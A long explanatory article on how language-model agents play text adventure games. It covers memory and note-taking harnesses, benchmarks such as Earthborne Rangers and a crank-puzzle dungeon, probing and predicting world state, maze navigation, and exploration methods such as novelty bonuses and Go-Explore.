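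EvoTest uses one model to play and another, OpenAI's o3, to revise the player's set-up after each episode. The second model, the Evolver, reads the transcript and proposes several new versions. It can rewrite the player's instructions, change settings such as how random the player's choices are, and alter the code that condenses the history into milestones. EvoTest also keeps one table of commands that earned points and another of commands that made no progress. If the player reaches a situation in the first table, it gets a hint about what worked there before.

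The harness then chooses which version to play next by adding a bonus to each version's average score, with larger bonuses for versions it has tried less often. The previous version remains a candidate, so a new version doesn't permanently replace it after one lucky game.

When He and colleagues removed parts of EvoTest one at a time, its result on Detective fell from 0.94 to 0.82 without the tables of past commands and to 0.52 without the rewritten instructions. Replacing o3 with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the Evolver, which rewrites the instructions, lowered the result to 0.68, even though the model playing the game stayed the same. The quality of the Evolver thus mattered more than the tables. Much of that quality came from the researchers' long, detailed prompt. When they told the Evolver only to analyse the game and improve the instructions, the result was 0.65.

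EvoTest was the only method to win Detective and Library. It scored 0.14 on Zork I, an average of about 49 out of 350 points. Episodes are too short for even the walkthrough to collect most of the points, so no memory could have brought the score near 1.

### Writing down what the agent has not tried

A summary of past games describes what the agent did, so an agent that follows it may keep repeating the best approach it has found. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this exploration collapse. In most of the paper's comparisons on three Jericho games, a Reflexion agent had a higher average score than an agent with no memory but a lower best score.

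APEX keeps a map of milestones, such as "collect the brass lantern", with the commands that achieve each one and links to the milestones that must come first. For each milestone, it records the number of attempts and the average and spread of the rewards. During a game, APEX picks the next milestone from those whose prerequisites the agent has met, always trying new ones first. If none are new, it draws a random number around each milestone's average reward and picks the milestone with the highest number. The range of the draw is wider for milestones with more varied rewards or fewer attempts.

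Every few episodes, a model reads summaries of the recent games and corrects the map. It then looks for things that the agent saw but never pursued and adds them as new milestones, a step that Li and colleagues call Fork Discovery. The harness also passes credit back along the links:

$$G_v = r(v) + \gamma \sum_{u} G_u$$

Here $r(v)$ is the reward for milestone $v$ itself, and the sum covers the milestones that $v$ directly makes possible and that the agent attempted in that episode. Suppose finding a key earns no points but lets the agent open a treasure room worth 20 points, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The key then gets a credit of 18. If the agent also rang a bell on the way there, the bell gets no credit, because no link connects it to the room.

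Li and colleagues gave each agent 50 episodes per game, all with Gemini 3 Flash. These are average scores over the last five episodes, in five of the nine games:

| Agent | Zork I | Zork III | Detective | Deephome | Pentari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39.8 | 2.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 | 6.0 |
| Transcripts | 46.0 | 2.4 | 130.0 | 29.0 | 7.0 |
| Reflexion | 59.8 | 3.0 | 144.0 | 29.6 | 10.0 |
| EvoTest | 42.0 | 2.4 | 314.0 | 56.8 | 16.0 |
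| APEX | 73.0 | 4.6 | 322.0 | 103.4 | 46.0 |

APEX had the highest score in all nine games. Without Fork Discovery, its score fell from 46 to 24 on Pentari and from 29 to 5 on Ztuu, but only from 73 to 65 on Zork I. In Deephome, Fork Discovery added the milestone "Restore City Power", which requires two earlier achievements, and the score rose from 33 to 71.

When the model revised the map after every episode instead of every five, the score on Zork I dropped to 34.6, below that of the agent with no memory. One game gives too little evidence for revising a plan, and the map became unstable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that APEX can only suggest things that appeared in its past games, so it may miss a well-hidden puzzle.

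### Repeating a good game

Agents also fall short because they find a good sequence of commands and then fail to repeat it. In *Actions Should Earn Their Credit*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the last four episodes matched the agent's best score. With 50 episodes of 50 commands on five Jericho games, EvoTest matched its own best in 55% of those final episodes. JitRL, which raises the probability of commands that led to rewards in earlier games, did so in 5%.

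Their method, EARN, also adjusts the probabilities of the commands that the model proposes, but it gives less credit for reaching a score that the agent has already reached several times. When the score rises, the commands that led up to it share the credit. The command at position $i$ of $L$ gets

$$c_i = \left(1 - \frac{i}{L}\right)\ell + \frac{i}{L}\,h,$$

so the credit grows towards the command that scored. For new progress $h$ is 1, and for familiar progress it is smaller. For example, if four commands lead to a new high score and $\ell = 0.2$, they get 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the agent has reached that score many times before, with $\ell = 0$ and $h = 0.3$, they get about 0.08, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.3.

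EARN also saves its best sequence of commands. In the last four episodes, the harness replays that sequence without calling the model, as long as each situation matches the recorded one. If a situation differs, the model takes over again.

With 50 episodes of 50 commands, EARN matched its best score in each of the last four episodes on all five games. In those episodes it averaged 54 points on Zork I, compared with 47.5 for JitRL and 41 for EvoTest, and 340 on Detective, compared with 310 for both. Replaying a saved sequence tests only storage, which computers do very well, and Sun and colleagues directly reward replay by scoring only the last four episodes. But replay didn't account for the whole gain. On Ztuu, with 30 episodes of 30 commands, removing either replay or the credit for new progress cut the score from 20.8 to 12.

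ScienceWorld is a better test of whether the agent learned something general, because the objects and rooms change between episodes and a saved sequence of actions often stops working. On the task of testing whether a substance conducts electricity, EARN scored 87.3 after 10 episodes and JitRL 47.5. But EARN's score dropped to 75 after 30 episodes, and from 82 to 60.5 on the version with unknown substances.

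The three studies disagree about the older methods. Reflexion clearly beat plain transcripts in tests by He and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Sun and colleagues used the open model Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters and much shorter episodes, and in their tests Reflexion scored 2.5 on Zork I while plain transcripts scored 41.3. Notes from a model that writes them poorly may be worse than no notes. EvoTest beat Reflexion on every game in its own developers' experiments but lost to it on Zork I in those of Li and colleagues. In each study, the researchers' own method scored highest. The scores are good evidence that some kinds of notes work better than others with a given model, but they are weak evidence for a general ranking.

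### Learning a game that is not in the training data

Models' training data includes text about Zork, so an improvement over repeated games may partly come from notes that help the model retrieve what it learned in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoided this by choosing an obscure card-based board game, Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. It is not strictly a text game, but the agents play it through text. The part that Epoch AI uses takes a person two to four hours to play through.

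Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. The agents had the rulebook, a card database, a map and a place to keep notes, and played the game 10 or 30 times. They knew that only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an experienced player reached. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored better than models from a year earlier, but they did so from their first playthroughs.

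Epoch AI then gave the models a guide with an experienced player's strategic and tactical advice, so that they no longer had to work out the lessons themselves. They completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives but were still far below the expert, so poor note-taking explained only part of the gap. Even with the guide, the agents played badly from turn to turn. For example, they took on more than three times as much "fatigue", the game's version of damage, as the expert did. A later guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect.

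Later models have beaten the July result. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's regularly updated page, reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have performed above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the top human. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares an agent that plays ten times with one that plays twice and has to do its best right away. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one set-up, and other leading models gained two to three. Epoch AI also tried 18 playthroughs, which added little.

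When an agent's input reaches a set length, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and only the notes keep specific information reliably. Raising this limit helped one model and hurt another, which suggests that storage is not the main problem. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better with a limit of 250,000 tokens than when it could fill about 90% of its context window, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse with the lower limit.

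Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes at regular intervals. Epoch AI refused because part of what it wants to measure is whether agents keep good notes unprompted. It has since seen more capable models take better notes and gain more from practice.

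## What do text games show about world modelling?

An agent can remember everything a text game has printed and still be wrong about the game's current state, because the game doesn't describe every change. For example, when the agent takes a key that was the only item in a chest, the game prints only "Taken.", and the agent must infer that the chest is now empty. To do this, it needs a world model, a representation of the game's state and rules that lets it predict what a command will do.

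Text games are useful for studying world modelling because the game program stores the true state. Researchers can check a model's picture of the game world against that state fact by fact, which would be much harder with a novel or a news report.

Papers on text games use the term "world model" for at least three things, and a language model can have one without the others. It may carry information about the game's state inside its network as it reads, have a map good enough for planning a route, or be able to predict the next state from the current state and a command.

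### State inside the network

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied BART and T5, two language models that are tiny by today's standards. They trained both on 4,000 TextWorld transcripts from 79 generated worlds to generate the next command and the game's reply. The training data contained only text, not TextWorld's own list of facts. They then froze the models and trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict facts about the game from a model's activations.

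A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Testing whether a model represents the chest as open takes three steps:

1. The model reads the transcript. Averaging its vectors over every mention of the chest gives one vector, $m$.
2. The model reads the short sentence "the chest is open". Averaging its vectors for those words gives another vector, $p$.
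3. The probe computes a score $p^\top W_v\, m$ for each of three answers $v$ (true, false and unknown) and picks the highest.

The probe learns only the tables of numbers $W_v$, using transcripts that TextWorld labels with the correct answers. The correct answer is "unknown" when the player hasn't seen enough to tell, for example when nobody has tried the old key in the wooden door. Li, Nye and Andreas kept the probe this simple so that it could read out a state the model had already computed but couldn't compute one itself.

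They counted an entity as right if the probe got every fact about an object, or about a pair of objects, and a state as right if it got every fact about the whole situation. The results on new worlds, in per cent, were:

| What the probe had to work with | Entities right | Whole states right |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on general text and TextWorld | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART, trained on general text and TextWorld | 95.2 | 48.7 |
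| T5, trained on general text only | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| A network trained on TextWorld only | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| A network with random weights | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No network, just the most common state of each object | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The T5 probe's 96.9% accuracy on individual objects and pairs is less impressive than it looks, since guessing each object's most common state already gets 81.8%. Getting the whole state right is harder, and the probe did so about half the time. This is consistent with the 96.9% figure, because if errors were independent, a situation with 20 objects and pairs would come out entirely right $0.969^{20} \approx 53\%$ of the time. Most of the ability came from pretraining on general text, since a T5 that had never trained on TextWorld did far better than a network trained only on TextWorld.

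T5's vectors for one object also held facts about other objects. When Li, Nye and Andreas had the probe look for facts about one object in the vectors of another, such as facts about the chest in the vectors for the key, it still recovered 50.4% of whole states correctly, compared with 53.8% from the object's own vectors.

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it, as *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) points out. Li, Nye and Andreas therefore also edited the vectors and examined what the model then wrote, using a different set of texts, about beakers of coloured liquid. Two texts began with the same description of the beakers, but beaker 1 was then drained in the first and beaker 2 in the second. The researchers replaced the first text's vectors for beaker 2 with those from the second text. The edited representation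 stood for a situation found in neither text, with both beakers empty.

If the model relies on these vectors, its next instruction should not drain, pour or mix anything from either beaker. After the edit, 75% of T5's instructions met that condition, compared with 38% with the first text's own vectors and 29% with the second's. For BART the figures were 58%, 20% and 16%. So the models used what they had stored, at least in the beaker task. Li, Nye and Andreas didn't run the edit on TextWorld, so the evidence there is only that a probe can find the state.

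*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the beaker result as tentative evidence for an approximate representation, which seems fair. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* found that, on the same beaker texts, a model predicted both the state and the text better when it was also trained on the true state. The representation that a model forms from text alone must therefore be incomplete.

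### Routes through a maze

A model could correctly report that the chest is empty and still be unable to find its way back to it. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *MANGO*, tested navigation with 53 mazes from the Jericho games. For each game they recorded a walkthrough, with the game's text after every command, and marked by hand which commands changed the player's location. The model read as much of the walkthrough as fitted into about 4,000 tokens, then answered two kinds of question. For destination questions, it had to say where a list of moves led from a given starting point. For route questions, it had to give the moves between two places.

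Ding and colleagues give an example from Zork I. The walkthrough goes from the Dome Room down to the Torch Room, south to the Temple and south again to the Altar. One question asks how to get from the Altar to the Dome Room. The walkthrough never gives the answer, which is north, north and up, but a person can work it out by reversing the steps. Ding and colleagues call a question hard if it depends on a reversed step and easy if the walkthrough covers every step. Passages in these games don't always run both ways, so the team tried each reversed step in the game and dropped those that failed.

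A route counts as correct if it reaches the destination, even if it is longer than necessary. Destination answers can earn partial credit, $c = 1 - d/\ell$, where $d$ is the number of characters that must be changed, added or removed to correct the answer and $\ell$ is the length of the longer name. Answering "The House" instead of "House" earns $1 - 4/9 \approx 0.56$. Naming the wrong room can also earn credit if its name is similar to the right one.

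On the questions that both models answered, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had these success rates, in per cent:

| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination, easy | 57 | 86 |
| Destination, hard | 32 | 59 |
| Route, easy | 15 | 58 |
| Route, hard | 3 | 48 |

GPT-3.5 could sometimes follow directions but could hardly plan a route. GPT-4 was much better but still failed on about half of the routes. Both models sometimes invented a room or a passage, and one such mistake usually made the rest of the answer wrong. Larger mazes and rooms with similar names made even easy questions harder.

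Ding and colleagues write that people answered a sample of the questions perfectly, but in their detailed results the student authors got 82% of 31 route questions right, along with all 30 destination questions. They took about 15 minutes for each destination question and 30 minutes for each route question, and all of them needed notes, such as a hand-drawn map. The comparison is therefore between people who took notes and models that wrote out the path once.

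Knowing the map also helped the models play. Ding and colleagues collected 284 moments in the games where the best command was a movement, and asked each model to choose a command. Both GPT models did significantly better when the prompt also listed which direction led to which nearby place. The walkthrough in the prompt already implied that information, so the models had failed to extract it.

These models are from 2023, so we can infer little about current models from their scores. Models still had difficulty with reversed routes in 2025, when those in TextQuests struggled to get back down a cliff they had just climbed. The models in MANGO also didn't have to discover the maze's layout as a player would, because the walkthrough had already visited every room.

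### One command, two kinds of change

Prediction asks for more than a map. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, use the example of a cup in a sink. The player types "turn on sink", and the state changes in two stages:

| | Sink | Cup | Stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the command | Off | In the sink, empty | Off |
| Direct effect of the command | On | In the sink, empty | Off |
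| After the world has responded | On | In the sink, full of water | Off |

A model that predicts the full state has to write out the whole last row, including the stove, which the command doesn't affect, while a model that predicts only the changes writes that the sink is on and the cup is full. The game might print only a line about the sink, so the player would have to look at the cup or predict the change to learn that it is full.

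Wang, Todd and colleagues collected 76,369 such transitions from 31 small text games about everyday science, and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. For each one, GPT-4 received the true state, the command and, in most runs, the rules of the game. These are its best results, in per cent:

| What GPT-4 had to predict | Something changes | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| The direct effect of the command | 77.1 | 90.2 |
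| The world's own response | 49.7 | 93.8 |
| Both in one step | 59.9 | 73.9 |

GPT-4 was better at predicting the direct effect of a command, such as a sink turning on, than the environment's response, such as a cup in the sink filling with water. It handled most yes-or-no properties well and made its mistakes on those that need arithmetic, common sense or some science, such as temperature. When it had to predict both stages at once, it mostly predicted the command's direct effects and left unchanged some properties that it could predict correctly when asked about the second stage alone. Giving it the game's rules helped most with the environment's response. Without them, its best score on that stage when something changed was 24.4%.

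Four of the researchers did the same task on five games and got 80% right, while GPT-4 got about 50%. The gap is probably smaller on a typical game, because they chose the five games on which GPT-4 did worst and balanced the sample to put GPT-4 near 50%.

Wang, Todd and colleagues also calculate that a simulation with 59.9% accuracy per step would still be right after ten steps less than 1% of the time ($0.599^{10} \approx 0.006$). They didn't run a ten-step simulation. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every command changes something, but many commands in real play change nothing. No agent used the predictions, so the experiment can't show how accurate they would have to be to help one.

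A model can also write a world as a program instead of predicting each step. The program stores the state of each object, so a cup won't vanish halfway through a game, but the program's rules may be wrong. In *ByteSized32* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a game about burying treasure in which the player had to put the soil back into the hole before putting in the box. Only 51% of three-step sequences in GPT-4's games were physically accurate, even after it had a chance to revise the games.

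### Playing inside a predicted world

By the end of 2025, much smaller models could do far better after training on the environment. For *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextWorld and the online shop WebShop, recording 40,000 episodes of each text game and 70,000 of the shop. They added StableToolBench, a collection of single calls to software tools. They then trained models to write the environment's reply to each command, given the history, and to judge whether the player had finished the task.

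The first three columns below give the share of replies that matched the real one exactly, in per cent. The last column is about whole episodes and uses the trained model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained Qwen2.5 | Consistency over whole episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
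| ScienceWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0 | 0 | 48.9 | – |

Exact-match scoring depends heavily on wording, so it measures understanding poorly. Without examples, GPT-5 got 13% on ScienceWorld, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini got 41%. Three examples raised GPT-5's score on TextWorld from 9% to 44%, probably in large part because they showed it the game's wording.

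The scores near 100% also depend on what information the models had at the start. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, Li, Wang and colleagues put the full initial state in the prompt, including the contents of each closed cabinet. Without this, no model could predict what is in a random cabinet. If the prompt lists a mug in cabinet 3 and the player types "open cabinet 3", the model can nearly copy the answer. But if the player took the mug 15 turns ago, the model has to account for that and describe an empty cabinet. So the trained models are very good at tracking changes to a known world, but the test doesn't measure how well they discover an unknown one. TextWorld doesn't expose the full initial state, which is one reason its scores are lower.

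To test long sequences, the researchers let an agent play a whole episode against the model, up to 50 turns, and then replayed the same commands in the real game. The consistency ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed commands}}{\text{success rate when the agent plays the real game}}.$$

GPT-4o, for example, finished 58.0% of its ALFWorld tasks in the real game, and 57.4% of the episodes it had played against the world model succeeded when replayed in the real game, a ratio of 0.99. Small errors evidently did not accumulate as the ten-step calculation of 2024 implies.

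An average can hide a world model that makes games too easy to win. GPT-4o mini won every TextWorld game simulated by the trained Qwen2.5, but only 69% of those command sequences won the real game. The model had been trained on GPT-4o's play and had rarely seen the odd commands that a weaker agent tries. In a ScienceWorld test with less training data, training on recordings of several agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

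Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether the predictions helped an agent act, but only in WebShop. An agent there can't undo a purchase, so before checking out it used the world model to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and kept shopping if the prediction was failure. With up to two checks, the share of tasks completed rose from 29.4% to 32.4% for GPT-4o, from 17.7% to 33.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 61% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More checks didn't reliably help further. Claude peaked at 65% with four and was back at 62% when it could make 50. They did not try the equivalent in a text game, which would be to warn the agent before a command that leads to a dead state.

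In the text games, the predicted worlds were useful for training. A Qwen2.5 agent trained on 1,000 successful ScienceWorld episodes inside the world model did as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones, and an agent trained on both sets did better than either. But the world model had learned from 40,000 real episodes, so this did not reduce the amount of real play needed. Training an agent to predict the next state before its ordinary training also raised its final success rate in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. This result is more interesting because learning to predict improved the agent itself.

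### Worlds that keep running

In the shop and the kitchen, very little happens unless the player acts. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in September 2026 on simulated worlds where a lot happens even if the player does nothing, such as a town just before an epidemic or a leaking space station. The models read and wrote the state as text, and a program computed what really happened, though these are not text games in the usual sense.

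In one set of tests, the models had to predict which fields of the state would change and to what value. The score, F1, balances missed changes against invented ones:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct predictions}}{\text{predicted changes} + \text{actual changes}}$$

A model that predicts four changes when six occur, and gets three of them exactly right, scores $6/10 = 0.6$. The ranges over the eight models were:

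| | Detailed rules | Rules described in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting stage after stage, with no feedback | 0.24–0.72 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Predicting up to the next decision, then seeing the true result | 0.40–0.64 | 0.16–0.53 |

The general descriptions omit numbers such as how fast a leak empties a room. A model without feedback can only guess them, which partly explains its low score there. The models predicted which rules would take effect more accurately than they predicted the resulting values. With feedback, they could correct their errors during an episode, and accuracy with the general descriptions fell only from 0.43 at the start to 0.39 at the end. Without feedback, it fell from 0.68 to 0.44 even with the detailed rules.

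The models did poorly when they had to predict further ahead. None scored above 0.23 at predicting the state 48 time units later under a plan of their own, which is the kind of prediction that planning needs. Chen and colleagues score prediction separately from whether the agent reached its goal, so we can't tell from these scores how much better an agent with better foresight would do. Five of the eight models also ran only a selected part of the test, and the eight don't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

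In the other set of tests, a model received a story in instalments and had to carry out its events in the simulated world, including steps the story left out. Suppose a courier brings a card to a guard, who opens a gate. A model can set the gate to "open" without having the courier hand over the card first, so the final state is right but nothing in the world caused it. Chen and colleagues scored such causal links separately. In the hardest version, where the models also had to build the objects and rules, every model scored lower on these links than on any other measure. On average, the models satisfied 68% of the causal requirements in the easiest version and 36% in the hardest.

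### A crank that turns a room out of sight

All of these prediction tests give the model information that a player has to discover, whether the rules, the starting state or thousands of recorded episodes. In the dungeon that Derek James, who blogs as derekjames, built in spring 2026, the agent has to discover a hidden rule during a single game. A crank in the dungeon rotates another room, and the player needs three keys to get out.

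The main obstacle is the rotating room, which the player turns with a crank. The player first has to find the crank's handle in another room and fit it. A foyer lies between the crank room and the rotating room, so the player can't see the room turn and only hears grinding through the walls. The player can walk in from the foyer when the rotating room's southern opening lines up with the foyer's northern arch.

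By June, James's harness supplied a detailed memory, an inventory and a map that the agent could update. It also required the agent to write down its hypotheses and predict which action would best test them before every command, then revise the hypotheses afterwards. Even with this help, models up to Claude Opus 4.8 failed.

The models tended to look for the crank's effect near the crank. Some thought they had to solve the diagram beside it, which marks the open directions in green, and others thought the crank changed the exits of the room they were in. Some did connect it to the rotating room but misread the diagram. The models also had trouble with the usual routine of such games, which is to try a mechanism, walk around to see what changed, and remember which action caused it. A few got through the rotating room by luck. James tried having the model describe the world as an outside observer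 would, but that made little difference.

Newer models came closer. In *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games* (James, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got through, noticed that the open arch contradicted its idea of how the crank worked, and found the right explanation one turn later. But it never recorded the connection in its causal map, a diagram of causes and effects that James had by then added to the harness. This matters because the player has to turn the crank again later to reach other rooms. Claude Fable 5 did record it, as a link from one position of the crank to the open northern arch. Fable 5 eventually worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but never finished the dungeon.

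James reports in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* that the model finished the benchmark in August. It worked out what the crank did by testing two wrong guesses. It first guessed that the crank turned the foyer, so it turned the crank until the diagram showed east in green, walked to the foyer and found nothing changed. It then guessed that the crank opened a gold lock beyond the foyer when south was green. It turned the crank again and went to check the lock, noting that the trip would also show whether the foyer's northern arch had changed. The lock was still shut, but on the way back the model noticed that the arch was open and corrected its causal map.

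The agent's notes had listed the arch as something to check, so it did not find the answer purely by chance. A wrong hypothesis helped by leading the agent to look in another room, which the earlier models had often failed to do.

Claude Opus 5 took 76 turns to finish the whole dungeon, which a perfect player can finish in 48. It lost the most time on the silver key, which the player gets by using a magnifying glass to focus the lantern's light on a panel. It formed three wrong hypotheses and wasted seven turns. At one point it put the lantern down and almost left without it.

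This was one run by one model, and James had adjusted the harness the night before, so it isn't clear how much of the success is due to Claude Opus 5. The harness is a weaker explanation for the central step, because Claude Opus 4.8 had already had the map, the memory and the enforced hypotheses and still couldn't draw the right conclusion from them. James also checked that the harness hadn't leaked the solution, and the agent's detours make it unlikely that it already knew the answer. It would take more runs to find out how often Claude Opus 5 would solve the dungeon again, or how it would do without the harness.

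## What do text games show about exploration?

Claude Opus 5 got through James's dungeon because it walked away from the crank to see what had changed elsewhere. A player who doesn't yet know a world has to use commands to find things out, and text games make that difficult. Points are rare, and some important commands, such as taking the lantern in Zork I, earn none, so a player can go a long way in the wrong direction without any sign of it. Other important commands have no visible effect where the player gives them. Turning the crank, for example, produces only a grinding noise. Experiments can also do permanent damage. Trying every command on every object reliably finds hidden mechanisms, but it can also waste the lantern's fuel or use up an object on the wrong puzzle.

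### Why a player without memory goes in circles

*Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2018) reduces exploration to finding a coin at the opposite end of a chain of rooms. The game accepts five commands: "take coin" and "go" with each of the four compass directions. The agent combines two verbs with five nouns, so half of its ten possible commands, such as "take north", are invalid. Easy games have no dead ends. In hard games, every room on the way to the coin connects to two dead ends, so all four exits lead somewhere but only one leads closer to the coin. A game's level is the length of its shortest solution.

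A player that types commands at random has almost no chance of finishing a level 10 game. In a room on the path, six of the ten commands do nothing and two lead into dead ends, each of which takes about ten more commands to leave. A random player therefore needs about 15 commands to move one room forward or back along the path. Because it is as likely to go back as forward, it needs 80 or more such moves to get nine rooms ahead, which takes more than a thousand commands. Most of the training runs ended an episode after 50 commands.

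An agent that reacts only to the current text, and always responds to the same text in the same way, can get stuck in a loop. Suppose it enters a room with four exits and goes east into a dead end. When it goes back west, it reads the same room description as before and goes east again, repeating this until the episode ends. In a game without random events, such an agent can never leave a loop once it has returned to an earlier state.

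### Paying the agent for new rooms

The usual remedy in RL is to add a reward of the experimenter's own for reaching something new. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions. The cumulative bonus depends on how often the agent has seen an observation $o_t$ since training began:

$$r^{+}(o_t) = \beta \cdot n(o_t)^{-1/3}$$

With $\beta = 1$, as in their experiments, a room earns 1 point on the first visit, 0.5 on the eighth and 0.1 on the thousandth. The episodic bonus sets the count back to zero at the start of every episode:

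$$r^{++}(o_t) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } n(o_t) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The episodic bonus never fades, because the starting area counts as new again in each episode, but walking back and forth between two rooms earns nothing after the first visit to each. Neither this bonus nor the one that fades depends on the coin, so a dead end earns as much as a step in the right direction. Some earlier methods counted pairs of situation and command instead. Yuan and colleagues avoided this because most commands in a text game do nothing, and the agent would have earned rewards for trying new ones.

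They tried both bonuses on a network without memory, which took the current text and the previous command as input, and on one with a recurrent layer that carries information from turn to turn. Without a bonus, both networks failed even on simple games. The cumulative bonus helped somewhat on simple games and less on harder ones, while the episodic bonus remained very useful.

Yuan and colleagues ran a better test by giving the agents maps they had never seen. They trained the agents on up to 500 level 10 games, then turned off the exploration bonus and all learning before testing them on new games. After training on 500 easy games, the networks with and without memory both solved new easy games of level 30 almost perfectly. On hard games, the network without memory did best, with nearly perfect results.

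This was a surprise, since the episodic bonus was meant to teach the agent to use its memory. The record of its commands shows that, except when backing out of dead ends, it instead always tried the exits in anti-clockwise order from the one it had come in by. If it has just gone north, it tries east. If that is a dead end, it comes back west and tries north, and if that fails too, it comes back south and tries west. It needs only its previous command to choose the next one. Each room takes at most five commands this way, so a level 30 game takes at most about 150, within the 200 that the tests allowed.

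The strategy works only because the maps contain no loops. In a maze with loops, the same agent could walk in a circle forever. The novelty bonus produced a search strategy that works well on these maps but is of little use in Zork.

Counting also assumes that the agent can recognise a place it has seen before. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) examined three later RL methods that combine an episodic count with other novelty rewards, and all three failed to learn a grid-world task without the count. But if every state is unique, the count is always 1 and every step earns the same bonus. A text game could cause this by printing the number of turns in each observation. Counting only selected features, such as the player's coordinates, avoids the problem, but somebody has to know which features matter. The paper's own method describes each state by a vector $\phi(s)$ and pays

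$$b(s) = \phi(s)^\top C^{-1} \phi(s), \qquad C = \sum_i \phi(s_i)\,\phi(s_i)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where the sum runs over the earlier states of the episode and $\lambda$ is a small constant. If every state has a slot of its own in the vector, the bonus is $1/(n+\lambda)$ after $n$ visits, which is just a count. If two states have similar vectors, seeing one lowers the bonus for the other.

### The cellar in Zork I

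In Zork I, an agent that goes down to the dark cellar without the lantern scores points for getting there, but the trap door shuts behind it and a grue soon kills it. Its mistake was not taking the lantern from the living room several commands earlier.

*How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu et al., 2020) defines a bottleneck as a state that agents can't get past because they don't see the right sequence of commands often enough to learn it. Its agent, MC!Q\*BERT, keeps a knowledge graph and earns a small reward for every new fact in it, so it earns a reward for picking up the lantern even though the game awards no points for that. If its rewards stop growing for long enough, the agent treats this as a sign of a bottleneck and freezes the policy that got it that far. It then steps back through the states that led there and trains a new policy from each until one gets further. An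 agent that backs up as far as the living room has another chance to pick up the lantern. The paper reports that MC!Q\*BERT was the first learning agent to get past the grue.

XTX, by Tuyls and colleagues, also returns to the edge of known territory before trying anything new. It first imitates earlier runs, and the novelty bonus steers it only after the imitation ends. An episode can last up to 50 commands longer than the longest of those runs. Q-learning builds each estimate on other estimates, so it can become unstable over long chains of commands, and Tuyls and colleagues hoped that a short exploration phase would reduce this problem.

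### Go back first, then explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues had already made the return the heart of a method in *Go-Explore* (2019), which they designed for Atari games with rare rewards. They saw two weaknesses in novelty rewards. An agent may use up the bonus around a promising place, and then nothing draws it back there. If it does try to go back, the random actions it takes in order to explore tend to throw it off course before it arrives. Go-Explore separates the two activities:

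1. Keep an archive of the states the agent has reached, with the score and the actions that led to each.
2. Pick one of them, with a preference for those that the agent has rarely started from.
3. Return to it by loading a saved game or repeating the recorded actions, without any exploring on the way.
4. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
5. Add any new states to the archive. If the agent has found a better way to a known state, meaning a higher score or the same score in fewer actions, replace the old one.

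This method averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous record, on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which earlier agents had made little progress.

The archive needs a rule for when two states count as the same, and a bad rule can discard what the agent needs. Suppose the rule compares only room names. The agent reaches Zork's living room once without the lantern and once with it. The score is the same both times, but picking up the lantern takes an extra command, so the archive keeps the visit without it. Adding the inventory to the rule would solve this, but it would multiply the number of states. Ten rooms and five portable objects already give $10 \times 2^5 = 320$ combinations of location and inventory, and most of the differences between them don't matter.

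### Where a mug is likely to be

A novelty bonus makes an unopened drawer and an unopened fridge equally attractive. A language model has read about enough kitchens to know better, and in ALFWorld that saves a lot of commands. If an agent checks places in a certain order and the object is in the $i$-th place with probability $p_i$, it will look in

$$\sum_i i\,p_i$$

places on average, which is lowest when it starts with the likeliest. Say a mug is on the countertop with probability 0.6, in the sink with 0.2, and in a cabinet or on a shelf with 0.1 each. An agent that follows this order checks 1.7 places on average, and one that picks a random order checks 2.5. The advantage grows with the size of the room. In a living room with 31 places, a search in random order takes 16 on average.

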